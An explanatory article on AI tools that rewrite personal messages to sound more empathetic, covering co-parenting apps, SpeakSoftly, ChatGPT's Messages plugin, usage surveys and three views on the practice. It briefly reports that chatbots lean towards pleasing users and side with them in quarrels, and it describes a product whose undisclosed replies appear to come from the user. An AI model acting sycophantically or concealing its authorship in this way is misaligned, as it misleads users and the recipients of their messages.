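# AI systems that rewrite personal messages to sound more empathetic: how they work, whether they help, and when they manipulate relationships

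## What these systems are and why softer wording might help

AI systems that rewrite personal messages change the wording, or suggest changes, to make a message sound less hostile or more understanding. For example, a separated mother types an angry reply about a missed pickup, and the program offers her a calmer version before she sends it. Some of these systems are built into messaging apps. Others are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, where people paste in a draft and ask for something gentler. A few work on the recipient's side and soften the message that appears on their screen.

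These systems are a form of AI-mediated communication. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined the term as communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages to achieve a communication or interpersonal goal. The definition covers everything from autocorrect and Gmail's suggested replies to video filters that change a caller's face, so they also listed ways in which such systems differ. A system can change one word or write the whole message, and it can wait for the sender's approval or run without it. It can work for the sender or the receiver, in text, audio or video. Someone must also choose what it optimises for, since the same technology could make a message more attractive, more trustworthy, funnier or more dominant.

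The systems covered here work on text and aim to make messages less hostile or sound more empathetic. They vary a lot in other ways. Rewriting is any change that an AI makes or proposes to the wording of a person's message, even softening one adjective. Reframing is a more ambitious kind of rewriting that turns blame or attack into a statement of what happened and what the sender feels and needs.

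Companion chatbots differ from rewriting tools because the user talks to the machine and no second person receives a message. Hancock and colleagues exclude assistants such as Siri and Alexa for this reason. They also exclude news feeds and email filters, which support human communication only indirectly. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed US internet users in May and classified 27% as using chatbots for emotional or social purposes, a category that includes entertainment. Of that group, 29% used AI for problems in their personal relationships, which is about 8% of online adults. That figure doesn't measure rewriting, because people may discuss a problem with a chatbot without ever sending a message.

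People also ask chatbots to judge who is right in a quarrel, which is different from asking them to reword one side's case. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. One is by a writer who uploaded her entire chat history with her boyfriend, asked for an assessment, and was told that he was the better communicator. But many chatbots lean towards pleasing the user and so tend to take the user's side in an argument, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026).

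The line between an instrument and a system with its own perspective isn't always clear. Flagging "you always do this" as an attack involves a judgement of sorts about the exchange. Wang and Luppi draw the line at interpretation. They treat a model that only fixes spelling as an instrument, but argue that one that assesses the situation and proposes what to say adds its own perspective to the relationship.

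### Felt, expressed and perceived empathy

A message can be "more empathetic" in three senses. Felt empathy is what the sender feels for the other person. Expressed empathy is what the words convey. Perceived empathy is what the recipient believes the sender feels. In an easy conversation, all three match.

Felt, expressed and perceived empathy can easily occur separately, though. One Reddit user whom Wang and Luppi quote knew they were sorry but could not find an apology that didn't sound defensive. If a man pastes his sister's message about her divorce into a chatbot and sends back the warm reply without reading it, his words express empathy he has not felt. Perceived empathy can also change on its own. In another thread, a wife learned that ChatGPT had written all her husband's cards and several months of his apologies. Neither the words on the cards nor whatever he had felt when he gave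 them to her had changed, but she now had reason to doubt that he had felt any of it.

A rewriting system directly changes only the empathy a message expresses. It can affect what the sender feels or what the recipient believes only through the words. Wang and Luppi make a similar distinction in sociological terms between feeling labour (the inner work of having the emotion) and articulation labour (the work of putting it into words a partner can understand), and they argue that people can readily delegate only the second. They concede that the two are not fully separate. Some users could not tell whether they were angry or hurt until they started typing to the chatbot, so finding the words helped to form the feeling.

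### Why text escalates conflict

Wording matters in a text message partly because the reader has little else to go on. According to research reviewed in *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rewriting tool for couples, readers have to fill in the missing tone of voice, facial expression and touch, and those who are already upset tend to interpret a message by that feeling rather than by what it says. "Fine, do what you want" can be generous or angry, and if it were spoken aloud, the tone of voice would usually make clear which. The paper also cites work by Scissors and Gergle in which people with lower self-esteem were more prone to negative readings over instant messaging than face to face, and came away with a significantly worse view of how the conflict discussion had gone.

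When one partner is verbally aggressive, the other tends to be too. As both get more upset, they fall back on criticism, contempt, defensiveness and stonewalling (shutting the other person out), and the conversation gets worse. Either partner could make a repair attempt, such as a joke or an apology, to calm the argument. Chan and colleagues argue that this is often unrealistic to expect of people in intense distress, so they want to provide help during the fight rather than in a workshop beforehand.

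Stopping one hostile message might also prevent the ones that would have followed. The correlation alone doesn't show this. Both partners may be aggressive because their relationship is troubled, in which case softening one message would change little. Still, the reciprocal pattern makes the idea worth testing.

Many people seem to know that text is poorly suited to delicate conversations. When the polling firm YouGov asked Americans in February 2026 why they choose to call, the leading answers included that a call feels more personal (11%), avoids misunderstandings (9%) and suits urgent, serious or sensitive matters (8%). But 68% said that messaging had replaced at least some of their phone calls, so many delicate conversations presumably happen by text anyway.

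One advantage of text over speech is that people can change an insult after typing it but before sending it. Any rewriting on the sender's side depends on that delay.

### Nonviolent Communication and the sense of being understood

Some designers base their idea of a better message on Nonviolent Communication (NVC), a method that the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed from Carl Rogers's person-centred psychology. Its premise is that conflict comes from unmet needs, and that people can state those needs without judging each other. Trainers and mediators have used NVC in schools during racial integration, in prisons and in health care (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*).

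The method has four steps. Suppose a woman's partner came home late without calling, and she drafts the message "You're so selfish, you never think about me."

- **Observation:** what happened, with no evaluation in it. "You got home at nine and I hadn't heard from you." Both "selfish" and "never" have to go.
- **Feeling:** a specific emotion of her own. "I was worried, and then I was hurt." Saying "I felt ignored" would slip the accusation back in.
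- **Need:** what lies behind the feeling. "I need to know what to expect in the evenings."
- **Request:** a clear, specific, positive action. "Would you text me if you'll be later than seven?" Her partner must be free to refuse without blame or punishment.

The rewritten message still contains a complaint, arguably a clearer one than the original. NVC treats anger as a signal of an unmet need mixed with judgemental thoughts, so the aim is to keep the need and drop the judgement. The method suits software because its four steps are close to a template, and language models are good at filling in templates.

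Chan and colleagues point to studies in which NVC programmes for couples increased empathy and marital satisfaction, but those couples were practising a skill, which someone who accepts a rewrite may not be doing. Wolfe and colleagues interviewed 14 certified NVC trainers, all of whom distinguished following the format from caring about the connection with the other person. One trainer warned that a speaker who keeps the wording but wants only to get their own way has "weaponized" the method.

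NVC describes what the sender should write. The recipient might benefit through perceived partner responsiveness, which is a person's sense that their partner understands, values and cares about them. The concept comes from a model of intimacy that the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988. In that model, one person reveals something, the other responds, and closeness grows if the first person feels understood, validated and cared for. These feelings are the recipient's beliefs about their partner, so they belong with perceived empathy. A partner can care a great deal and fail to convey it, and a text message has few ways to show care besides its wording.

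Softer wording could plausibly improve a relationship because a message that names what the other person needs can make them feel understood. This depends on the recipient taking the words as evidence of the sender's attention. A sentence that shows a close understanding of someone's worries is weaker evidence of attention if the understanding may have come from software. Wolfe and colleagues use the term "empathy fog" for the resulting uncertainty, in which the recipient, and sometimes the sender, can't tell how much empathy, attention and effort the sender put in.

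### How many people do this

The available surveys give only a rough idea of how often people use AI for personal messages. All of them come from the United States, and none separates messages to partners, relatives and friends from other messages or measures whether people were trying to sound kinder.

The closest measure of how many people use these systems is a YouGov survey of 2,442 US adults, conducted from 3 to 5 February 2026. In the previous month, 13% had used AI built into a messaging app to rewrite or edit a message, and 13% had used it to draft one from scratch. Among Gen Z, 22% had rewritten or edited one. Two-thirds of all adults had used no such feature. These figures leave out drafts pasted into a separate chatbot and presumably include some messages to colleagues.

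Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), based on a December 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, gives a much higher figure, reporting that 45% use AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. That category is very broad, and the 45% may not refer to all adults. Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) gives the same 45% for a survey of 993 people in summer 2025, in which only 10% said they do not use AI in their personal lives. In the December survey, 22% of adults said they never used AI. The 10% and 22% fit together best if the question about personal use went only to AI users, in which case the share of all adults would be closer to 35%.

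The share of people who have ever used AI to write an email is lower still, at 20% in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens from 1 to 5 April. In the same survey, 52% would not consider it. Among those who write with AI, 45% have had it reword particular sentences, 32% have had it revise whole documents or messages, and 14% have sent a wholly AI-written text without editing it. The last figure was 8% when YouGov asked a similar question in August 2025, but the subgroups are modest in size, so the rise may be partly noise.

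Usage data also suggest that people who use ChatGPT for writing mostly want help with text they already have. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, summarised by United Nations University, about two-thirds of writing requests were to modify, edit or translate the user's own text. Only 1.9% of all messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Newsday reported that by June 2026 OpenAI classed 9% of ChatGPT messages as "self-expression", but that category includes casual chat as well as relationship advice.

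Even the 13% would mean more than 30 million American adults. How many of them were trying to calm a quarrel is anyone's guess.

### Sender, recipient and provider

A rewritten message involves a sender, a recipient and a provider, which is the company or research group that builds the system and sets its goals and defaults. Wang and Luppi use the term "covert triad" for a conversation that appears to be between two people when a third party has shaped what one of them says and only the sender knows. Their sample can't show how common covert triads are, because they searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which tend to find cases that caused problems.

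The sender and recipient of a message often want the same thing. Help with wording can serve both partners in a couple if they don't share a native language or if one of them has dyslexia. People interviewed in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) thought such uses could be justified. The same article describes an art project that collected anonymous confessions about AI from passers-by. One person confessed to winning an argument with AI's help and was "not proud" of it.

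That sender's interest differed from the recipient's. Recipients want decent treatment, but they also want to know where they stand. A father about to propose a change to the holiday schedule is better off knowing whether his ex-wife is furious, and a softened message may hide her anger. He may also object to her pasting his texts into a chatbot to answer them. In an earlier study that Wang and Luppi cite, an interviewee balked at doing this with a partner's messages because "it's also their texts".

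Providers want people to keep using the product, and Newsday noted that AI companies often retain conversations to train new versions of it. Providers also decide how gentle a "gentle" rewrite is. A sender who reads each suggestion can overrule that choice, but some people would give up this check. In late June 2026 YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do without human oversight, and 28% said they would definitely or probably let it handle their calls and messages and reply for them. The provider's defaults would then shape what recipients read, and senders might never have seen those replies.

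## How the systems spot hostility and rewrite a message

Suppose a separated mother types this to her daughter's father: "You forgot to collect Mia again. Once more and I call my lawyer." A rewriting system can take up to five steps before he reads anything. Something triggers the system, it checks whether the wording is hostile, generates new wording, and shows the result to someone, and then a person or a setting determines what is delivered. The simplest systems stop after the check and only display a warning.

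This message is a harder test than a plain insult. "Forgot" is partly a guess about why the father wasn't there, since he may have been stuck in traffic. "Again" refers to earlier missed pickups. The second sentence is a threat, but it's also information he would probably want before he misses another pickup.

### SpeakSoftly, step by step

Chan and colleagues published the instructions that their chat app, SpeakSoftly, gives to its language model, so we can follow a message through most of the process. They built the app for couples rather than separated parents, but the Mia message would go through the same steps.

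When the sender presses Send, the app intercepts the message, which means holding it back before delivery so that the sender can reconsider it. The app's server then passes the text to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model. Chan and colleagues chose Gemini partly because developers can adjust its safety filters. Strict filters might stop the model from processing the insults it is supposed to catch.

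The model then classifies the message as destructive or normal. Destructive messages contain personal judgements ("You are just selfish"), labels, commands ("You must listen to me") or accusations aimed at the partner. Some versions of the instructions also include obvious sarcasm meant to hurt. Normal messages include flirting, sulking and complaints about one's own mood, with "You'll be the death of me one day, hmph!" given as an example. The instructions describe the vast majority of messages as normal and call for the minimum necessary intervention, which favours letting messages through. If the model finds nothing destructive, the app delivers the message at once.

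The app would probably stop "You forgot to collect Mia again" because it is an accusation. It is less clear whether the app would stop "Once more and I call my lawyer", because the definition doesn't mention threats. This omission is odd, since the paper lists threats among the destructive patterns that need addressing.

When the model does find aggression, a pop-up appears on the sender's screen. In the fuller versions of the app it starts with what the sender may be feeling and needing, then points to the words that conflict with NVC and recalls its four steps. It ends with a suggested revision. For the Mia message, that might be:

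"You weren't there to collect Mia today, and it has happened before. I was worried about her. I need to know that she won't be left waiting. Will you tell me by noon if you can't make it?"

The mother never wrote that she was worried. NVC calls for a feeling, so the model has to supply one, but she may simply have been furious. The noon deadline is also a guess, and the rewrite leaves out the lawyer. Only she can tell whether the new message is still what she means.

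She can edit her message along the suggested lines, ignore the advice, or press a skip button that sends her original immediately. The app never sends the revision for her. Her partner sees none of this, because Chan and colleagues worried that if both people could see the comments, the app would become a referee and the couple would start a new argument about who was right. One of the nine people they interviewed beforehand said her partner already treated her descriptions of her feelings as evidence against him.

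The app has three modes, and each adds something to the one before:

- **Basic Reminder** only tells the sender that it has detected verbal aggression. It tests whether a pause is enough.
- **Neutral Guide** adds the explanation and the suggested revision, in a tone that the paper describes as objective and robotic. It also adds a separate guide to the conversation.
- **Empathetic Guide** gives the same help in the voice of a gentle friend. When someone revises an intercepted message, the app rewards them with a thumbs-up and points on a private scoreboard.

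The points address a real complaint, though they may seem silly in the middle of a fight. Another interviewee said he gave up restraining himself during arguments because it left him feeling wronged, with no reward for the effort.

The instructions for the two guide modes are more alike than their names suggest. Even Neutral Guide is told to use a "professional, concise, and empathetic tone". The clearest differences are the friendly persona and the rewards, which makes it harder to say why the two modes performed differently when 18 couples tried them.

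The separate guide runs only when someone taps a robot icon. It reads the last 20 messages, quotes from them and explains the feelings and needs behind them in under 400 characters. The paper presents it as a way to understand both people, but the guide's instructions devote far more space to the partner's feelings than to the user's. Someone who opens it just after being insulted may read mostly about what the other person needs.

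The paper describes the 20-message window only for this guide. The interception check seems to use only the new message, so it can't account for how many pickups the father has missed.

### The same words in different relationships

That missing history can change what a message means. If the father missed one pickup because he was in hospital, and the mother brings up her lawyer every week, the Mia message looks like bullying. If he has left Mia waiting five times this term, it looks fairly restrained.

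In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested how much such background matters. They used GPT-4 to write 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and romantic partners, along with two backstories for each. One backstory made a chosen character easier to sympathise with, and the other made that character look worse. In one example, a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me." The remark is a tender expression of grief with one backstory and controlling with the other.

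The researchers then had 91 crowd workers rate 120 of the conversations. Each worker saw only favourable or only unfavourable backstories, while the dialogue stayed the same. An unfavourable backstory made people rate the character as a more problematic communicator by 0.55 standard deviations, but the difference was only 0.23 for single lines of dialogue. The largest effect was on sympathy for the character, which was 0.92 lower with an unfavourable backstory. A statistical analysis suggested that this loss of sympathy explained part of the harsher judgement.

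Three language models then rated the same lines on a four-point scale. They received either the line alone, the line with the whole conversation, or the line with the conversation and the backstory. Shen and colleagues scored them against the human ratings with F1, an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect. Including the conversation generally improved the scores. Adding a favourable backstory did not significantly improve any model's score. Adding an unfavourable one had mixed effects, raising GPT-4o's score from 43.0 to 45.6 but lowering Llama 4 Maverick's from 52.8 to 37.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45.3 to 37.4.

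The paper suggests that the models may have treated a troubled past as justifying harsh words. Its error analysis fits this poorly, since Llama and Gemini rated the lines of badly portrayed characters as *more* problematic than people did. They may instead have rated everything an unsympathetic character said more harshly. A detector that does this could flag a harmless text about dinner because the couple had a terrible fight last month.

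When the backstory was favourable, all three models also made overly positive predictions about how a line would make the listener feel. This matters for rewriting as well as detection, because a system with the same bias would tend to overrate its own suggestions.

I would not put much weight on the exact scores.

The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the apparent error is probably noise in the labels. They were also strangers judging invented people, so they lacked the knowledge a daughter has of her mother. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may use a backstory much better.

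But even an excellent model needs to be given the history, and products differ in how much they provide. According to AppClose's *Co-Parent Assist™* page, its message checker for separated parents may read recent messages in the same chat. Sol Kennedy, the founder of BestInterest, another app for separated parents, said in Karen Covy's *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace* that it draws on the parents' whole message history and their parenting plan, the agreement about who has the children when. That would help it recognise a repeated missed pickup, but it couldn't take the hospital into account unless somebody had written it down.

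### From trained style models to written instructions

Before large language models, researchers mostly treated this kind of rewriting as style transfer, which means changing a sentence's style while keeping its content. They trained a model for a particular change, such as rude to polite, on large collections of sentences labelled by style. Ideally they had the same sentence in both styles, but people rarely write both an angry and a kind version of the same message.

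This kind of model can learn that polite sentences contain "please" and "could you" and rude ones contain insults. It might turn the Mia message into "Could you please remember to collect Mia?" That's more polite, but it has little to do with the mother's problem, which is that she can't rely on him. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewriting systems that ignored context tended to produce generic text.

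A developer using a large language model can describe the goal in ordinary language instead of training a new model. SpeakSoftly uses one general model to judge a message, explain the problem and suggest a revision. Its instructions include a few worked examples and require the model to choose a category before it responds. Chan and colleagues could make the app stricter about threats just by adding a line to the definition. Developers have used similar techniques to build assistants for political arguments and for peer supporters who answer people in distress.

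Some companies still train their models for the job. OurFamilyWizard, a long-established messaging and scheduling app for separated parents, further trains existing language models on what OurFamilyWizard (2025) describes as real co-parenting examples. The company runs the models on its own servers so that customers' data doesn't go to an outside provider. The training teaches a model what quarrels between separated parents are generally like, but it doesn't teach the model about any particular father.

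Phones' built-in tools have moved in the same direction. Apple's earlier Writing Tools panel had buttons labelled "Friendly" and "Professional". According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026), the new version drops that panel and lets people describe the change they want. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* still directs people who don't use the new Siri to Writing Tools. The new Siri is still in beta, available first in English and not initially on iPhones in the EU.

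The change gives the sender more control. Apple decides what counts as friendly when the mother uses the "Friendly" button, and the rewrite may drop her warning about the lawyer. In a written request, she can ask for a calmer message that keeps the warning, provided she knows she wants to keep it.

### Warnings

A warning alone leaves the Mia message as she typed it. The system tells her that the wording may cause trouble, and she decides what to do about it. Social networks have used such warnings on public comments, asking people to reconsider before they post.

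The tools for separated parents differ mainly in how much feedback they give the sender. TalkingParents' *How to use Sentiment Scanner?* describes a button that labels a draft positive, neutral or negative. Parents can scan their own messages but not the other parent's, and the other parent can't see the labels. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter™ for Messaging* describes the older tool, which gives feedback on language that might come across as upsetting, humiliating or aggressive.

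Custody X Change, a custody planning service, alerts a parent who types negative words. If the parent sends them anyway, the service puts those words in bold whenever either parent creates a report of the messages. Parents may well use such a report in a custody dispute. The mother would then have a strong reason to delete the line about her lawyer, but she would be acting out of fear of how the line looks rather than concern for the father.

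A warning can't distort what the sender means, because it doesn't change the text. But it offers little help to someone who knows her message is too harsh and can't think of another way to put it.

### Suggested rewrites

Most of the tools for separated parents now also suggest new wording. OurFamilyWizard's *How do I use Writing Assistant?* explains that ToneMeter highlights risky phrases in red as a parent types. A button brings up a suggested version, which the parent can regenerate, edit or compare with the original. Tapping "Apply to Draft" replaces the text in the message box, but the message isn't sent until the parent presses Send.

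The parent can also choose a considerate, casual, neutral, direct or professional tone. A considerate version of the Mia message might say, "I know afternoons are busy, but Mia had to wait again today. Could we make sure it doesn't happen next time?" A direct one might say, "You did not collect Mia today, and this has happened before. If it happens again, I will contact my lawyer." The direct version removes the anger but keeps the threat, and a father could reasonably find it more alarming than the original.

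On its *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* page, OurFamilyWizard promises neutral messages "no matter how you felt when you wrote the original version". This promise covers only the empathy a message expresses. The company also says the tool doesn't change the sender's meaning. That is a much stronger claim, and whether it is true depends on what the sender counts as her meaning.

OurFamilyWizard reports that during a six-month trial, an earlier version called ToneMeter AI helped rewrite over 10,000 messages for 2,500 parents, and that 90% of trial users found the suggestions helpful. That is about four messages per parent, so many can't have relied on it for everyday conversation. The figures also come from the senders and don't measure what the recipients thought.

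AppClose checks a message when the parent taps Send. A warning screen then lists possible problems, and the parent can send the original, edit it, or ask for a safer version, according to AppClose's *How do I use Co-Parent Assist while messaging*. Parents can turn off the automatic check for each chat. The timing resembles SpeakSoftly's and is useful in a quarrel, because an angry person is unlikely to look for a "check message" button. TalkingParents has also added rewriting to its scanner.

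Suggestions still reflect the provider's idea of a good message. Iowa State University's *Say It Better*, a prototype for young parents, produces a calm version by default and has a "Make it firmer" option. That option is useful for a mother who has already asked nicely several times, but she has to choose it, and many people accept whatever appears first.

The father usually can't tell whether she had help. In the trial described in OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI*, the other parent received a general notice that the sender might be using the tool, but the notice didn't identify particular messages. According to its current help page, OurFamilyWizard doesn't log whether the Writing Assistant shaped a message, and only the final version becomes part of the record. AppClose also leaves drafts out of the parents' records, but it may store the draft, the suggestion and related scores to run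 the feature, so an angry draft could remain on the company's server even if the mother decides not to send it.

### Full drafts from general assistants

With a general assistant such as ChatGPT, the mother doesn't have to write a message at all. She can type "Mia's dad missed pickup again, write something firm but nice" and get this:

"Hi, I wanted to check in about today's pickup. Mia was waiting and I know she was disappointed. I'd really like us to find a routine that works for everyone. Could we talk this week?"

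The assistant added nearly everything in this message except the mother's complaint, including Mia's disappointment. It also isn't specifically built to keep messages calm, so it could probably write a colder message, or one designed to make him feel guilty, if she asked. She has more control over the goal than she would in a co-parenting app.

Until recently she would have had to copy the draft into her messages herself. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search a person's texts, draft replies and send them (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac*, 2026). ChatGPT can now look up the earlier missed pickups instead of relying on her summary, which partly solves the problem of missing history.

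It does so by reading the father's messages. In *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, Sataua (2026) quotes the security expert Paul Walsh, who compares the plugin to spyware because the other people in a conversation never learn that it is there. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks "spyware" is a little too strong, since the user has to install the plugin and grant access, but he agrees that it creates significant risk. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for it and keeps the conversation on the user's computer by default. This protects the father from some leaks, but he still has no say in whether his messages are read.

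Apple also advertises that Siri can match a person's style, punctuation and tone in Messages and Mail. This should make a draft feel less foreign to the mother. It should also leave the father fewer clues that she didn't write it.

### Automatic replacement

In automatic replacement, a system changes a message or writes its own, then sends it without anyone checking it. OurFamilyWizard, AppClose and SpeakSoftly all avoid this by letting the user decide whether to send the message.

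By default, the ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages asks the user to approve each message and its recipients. But according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), the user can select "Always allow sending to this chat", and the plugin then stops asking in that conversation. OpenAI warns against giving this permanent approval.

The father might receive the same text as he would from a suggested rewrite: "Mia's pickup didn't happen today. Can you confirm that you'll be there on Thursday?" But the mother hasn't read it. If he answers "Thanks for being so understanding", she may not know what he's thanking her for. She may also believe she has warned him about the lawyer when she hasn't.

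### Filters on the recipient's side

BestInterest can soften the message after the mother has sent it. Kennedy got the idea during his own divorce, when the sound of a new message from his co-parent made his heart race. He hired a former coworker to act as a kind of customer service agent for the relationship, found that it helped, and later built software to do the same job.

The feature, called Message Shield, rewrites incoming texts in what Kennedy calls "mediator voice". In his example, one parent opens a reminder about a 3 p.m. soccer pickup with "Because you are always late". The other parent sees only that the first would like them to pick up the kids at 3 p.m. The rewrite is deliberately in the third person so that it reads like a report from a mediator.

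If Mia's father used the filter, he might read: "Mia's mother says that you did not collect Mia and that this has happened before. She would like you to be there next time." It's unclear whether the filter would keep the mention of the lawyer, which may be the most important part of the message for him. Kennedy describes the aim as keeping what concerns the children and removing the rest, and a legal threat about pickups arguably fits both categories.

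The app saves the original, and he can open it when he feels ready, perhaps with a therapist. It can also hold non-urgent notifications and deliver them hourly or daily, while passing on anything it classes as urgent straight away. It adds its own notes too, for example that a request conflicts with the parenting plan or with something the other parent said earlier. So besides softening messages, the filter comments on the sender, who isn't there to respond.

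BestInterest also reviews what the user sends, through a feature called Tone Guardian. In Solo Mode, only one parent needs the app. The app intercepts the other parent's texts and sends replies that appear to come directly from the user. Kennedy says that the other parent will never know unless the user tells them. Mia's mother could write for months without knowing that the man she writes to is reading summaries of her messages.

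### The families compared

| Family | Who sees the change | Who can refuse it | Whose goal it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | The sender sees the warning, and the text stays the same | The sender, by sending it anyway | The sender's wish to avoid a fight, by the provider's definition of hostility |
| Suggested rewrite | The sender | The sender | The sender's, within the tones that the provider offers |
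| Full draft from a general assistant | The sender | The sender | The sender's, as she describes it in her request |
| Automatic replacement | Nobody before delivery | Nobody for a given message, though the sender can withdraw permission | The sender's general instruction, as the system interprets it |
| Recipient-side filter | The recipient, who can open the original | The recipient | The recipient's wish for calm, by the provider's idea of what matters |

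## Three views on AI rewriting in close relationships

People disagree about how much of a personal message AI should write. Some would let it offer better wording, as OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant does. Others would have it coach the sender but leave the writing to her. A third group would keep it out of personal messages. Nearly all of them allow exceptions, so they agree on more than these positions suggest.

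### AI should offer better wording

The sociologist Christopher Bail came to this idea through political arguments. With Lisa Argyle and others, he built a chat tool for people on opposite sides of the gun control debate. In Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence*, he says researchers already know a good deal about what makes such conversations productive, but that it is very difficult to get opponents to meet and to find a skilled mediator. He also thinks arguments often get out of hand simply because people don't feel heard, feel disrespected or think they are talking past each other.

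His tool is meant to help people while they type. If a supporter of gun control writes "You are incredibly naive", a language model offers three alternatives. One restates the other person's view, another expresses appreciation for something in it, and the third only makes the message more polite. The sender picks one or sends the original.

Applied to partners and relatives, the argument goes roughly like this:

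1. Angry people often send words that they don't mean, or that stop the other person from hearing what they do mean.
2. A good mediator could help them find better words, but almost nobody has a mediator at hand while typing.
3. AI can suggest the kind of wording that a mediator would.
4. The sender sees each suggestion and can refuse it, so whatever she sends is still her own message.
5. Therefore, AI should offer senders better wording.

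Many people who use AI this way would accept the first step. The posts that Wang and Luppi collected most often described the practice as "translation". One user wrote that the feeling was already there and that they only needed words that wouldn't make things worse. The sociologist Georg Simmel gave a similar job to an impartial mediator, who strips the emotion from two people's claims and puts them neutrally to both sides.

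Help with wording is also much older than AI. Wang and Luppi give the examples of greeting cards and close friends, and cite the philosopher Ellie Anderson, who describes how women turn to friends to interpret men's sparse messages and draft replies. Anderson also notes that men often grow up learning not to put feelings into words. If so, a rule against AI help would be hardest on people who never learned to express their feelings and have no friend to ask.

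This view is most convincing for people who write in a second language or have dyslexia. Suppose a man is arguing with his wife in her first language. He is hurt, but the only word he can find is "angry". A tool that changes it to "hurt" makes his message more accurate.

These examples are better evidence for tools that help senders express what they have already decided to say than for tools that help them decide. Mia's mother doesn't need help finding the word "lawyer". Her decision to use it or leave it out is a choice about how to treat Mia's father, and a tool that suggests a rewrite without the word provisionally makes that choice for her.

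Bail's claims are also too modest to support the argument. He says his chatbot was designed to structure a conversation so that it goes better overall, not to stop an argument from escalating once it has started. But couples and separated parents often want help in the middle of a fight that has been going on for years. The case for AI rewriting in these relationships rests on an analogy with strangers discussing gun control, which may not hold.

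The sender's right to refuse a rewrite addresses the serious worry that the system will make her say things she doesn't mean. It doesn't protect the recipient, who has no say in whether he reads her words or a model's.

### AI should coach the sender

Wolfe and colleagues developed the most detailed version of this position, called Needs-Conscious Design. Besides the 14 NVC trainers, they recruited 13 people who used text-based communication every day. For six days, these participants kept a diary of the times they sought empathy online or someone sought it from them, producing 109 entries. Each then sketched one tool that would make online communication more empathetic and one that would make it less empathetic.

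From this material the researchers derived three pillars:

- **Intentionality** means that the sender feels she has chosen her words, and that the platform hasn't hurried her into them. One participant drew an ice cube that melts on the screen to slow the user down. As an example of bad design, another drew a timer that deletes a message if nobody answers it fast enough.
- **Presence** means that each person feels the other is there and paying attention. One participant sketched a note that people would have to read before writing, explaining when its owner was open to talking and how best to approach them. The bad design was an AI that notices when someone needs empathy and drafts the reply.
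- **Receptiveness to needs** means attending to what each person needs instead of who is right. A good tool might point out the needs behind a friend's message and leave the reply to the user. A bad one would keep reminding her that he has seen her last message and not answered.

The framework supports an argument of this kind:

1. A message helps a relationship when the sender has paid attention to what both people need.
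2. Good wording is no substitute for this attention, and someone can send it without having paid any.
3. Writing the message herself makes the sender pay attention, and helps both people know that she has.
4. AI can encourage this by slowing her down and asking questions, without supplying the text.
5. Therefore, AI should coach the sender and leave the writing to her.

One trainer suggested an AI that would ask people what it would be like to receive the message they are about to send. Mia's mother might then imagine having a bad afternoon and getting a text about lawyers. If she still decided to send it, the father would know she meant it.

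The claim about writing draws on Kelly and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that communication can mean more when it takes time and craft and somewhat stretches the sender's abilities. They argued that this effort also makes the sender feel closer to the recipient, which is why Wolfe and colleagues think empathy fog can affect the sender too.

Wolfe and colleagues cite a study of a messaging app for couples that distinguished personal effort from the effort of struggling with a system. Hunting through menus for the right button isn't a sign of love, so valuing effort doesn't require making messaging apps harder to use. A coaching tool can be easy to use as long as the sender still has to think about the other person.

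Chan and colleagues, who built SpeakSoftly, also prefer scaffolding, which is guidance that helps the sender write a better message without writing it for her. But in two of its modes, their app suggests a complete revised message, which a tired or angry person can copy out. Doing so may differ from tapping "Apply to Draft" in OurFamilyWizard only by a few seconds of typing.

Wolfe and colleagues also relate their framework to 2021 work on hard conversations online by Baughan and colleagues, who proposed "interpersonal design", in which designers prioritise the relationship when they build for conflict and good-faith disagreement. By that standard, a polite message that ends the conversation could be worse than a blunt one that gets both people talking.

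The framework has a narrow basis. The researchers derived 13 imaginary technologies from NVC teaching and had the 13 participants consider them before sketching anything, so it isn't surprising that the participants' designs fit NVC. The trainers also have a professional interest in people learning the skill for themselves. Even so, one trainer was optimistic about AI translating language that drives people apart into language that connects them, but thought that one AI talking to another would defeat the purpose.

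Coaching also requires the most effort when people are least able to make it. One diarist found it difficult to communicate with empathy when already distressed. A calming aid such as a melting ice cube won't help someone with dyslexia, or someone who has calmed down but still can't find the words.

Finally, Wolfe and colleagues insist on consent. Their questions for designers include whether users know that the tool may change their language and whether they can switch it off. All of the questions concern the user, and none concerns the recipient, who never installed the tool but also has to live with the changed language.

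### AI should stay out of personal messages

Sarah Newman, director of art and education at Harvard University's metaLAB, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that personal messages don't need to be perfect, and that their imperfections help make them authentic and endearing. In the same article, which ABC News carried, the researcher Scott Claessens said that effort signals that a person is invested in the relationship, though he thinks dyslexia or a language barrier could justify an exception. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour, is glad that people feel guilty about using AI for such messages, because she thinks guilt shows them where they are supposed to be human.

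A full argument for keeping AI out would need something like these steps:

1. Part of what a personal message gives is the sender's own effort to work out what to say to this particular person.
2. The recipient also learns from the wording, including the parts that are clumsy or angry.
3. When AI supplies or smooths the wording, the sender makes less of this effort and the recipient loses some of this information.
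4. Better wording isn't worth the loss.
5. Therefore, AI should stay out of personal messages.

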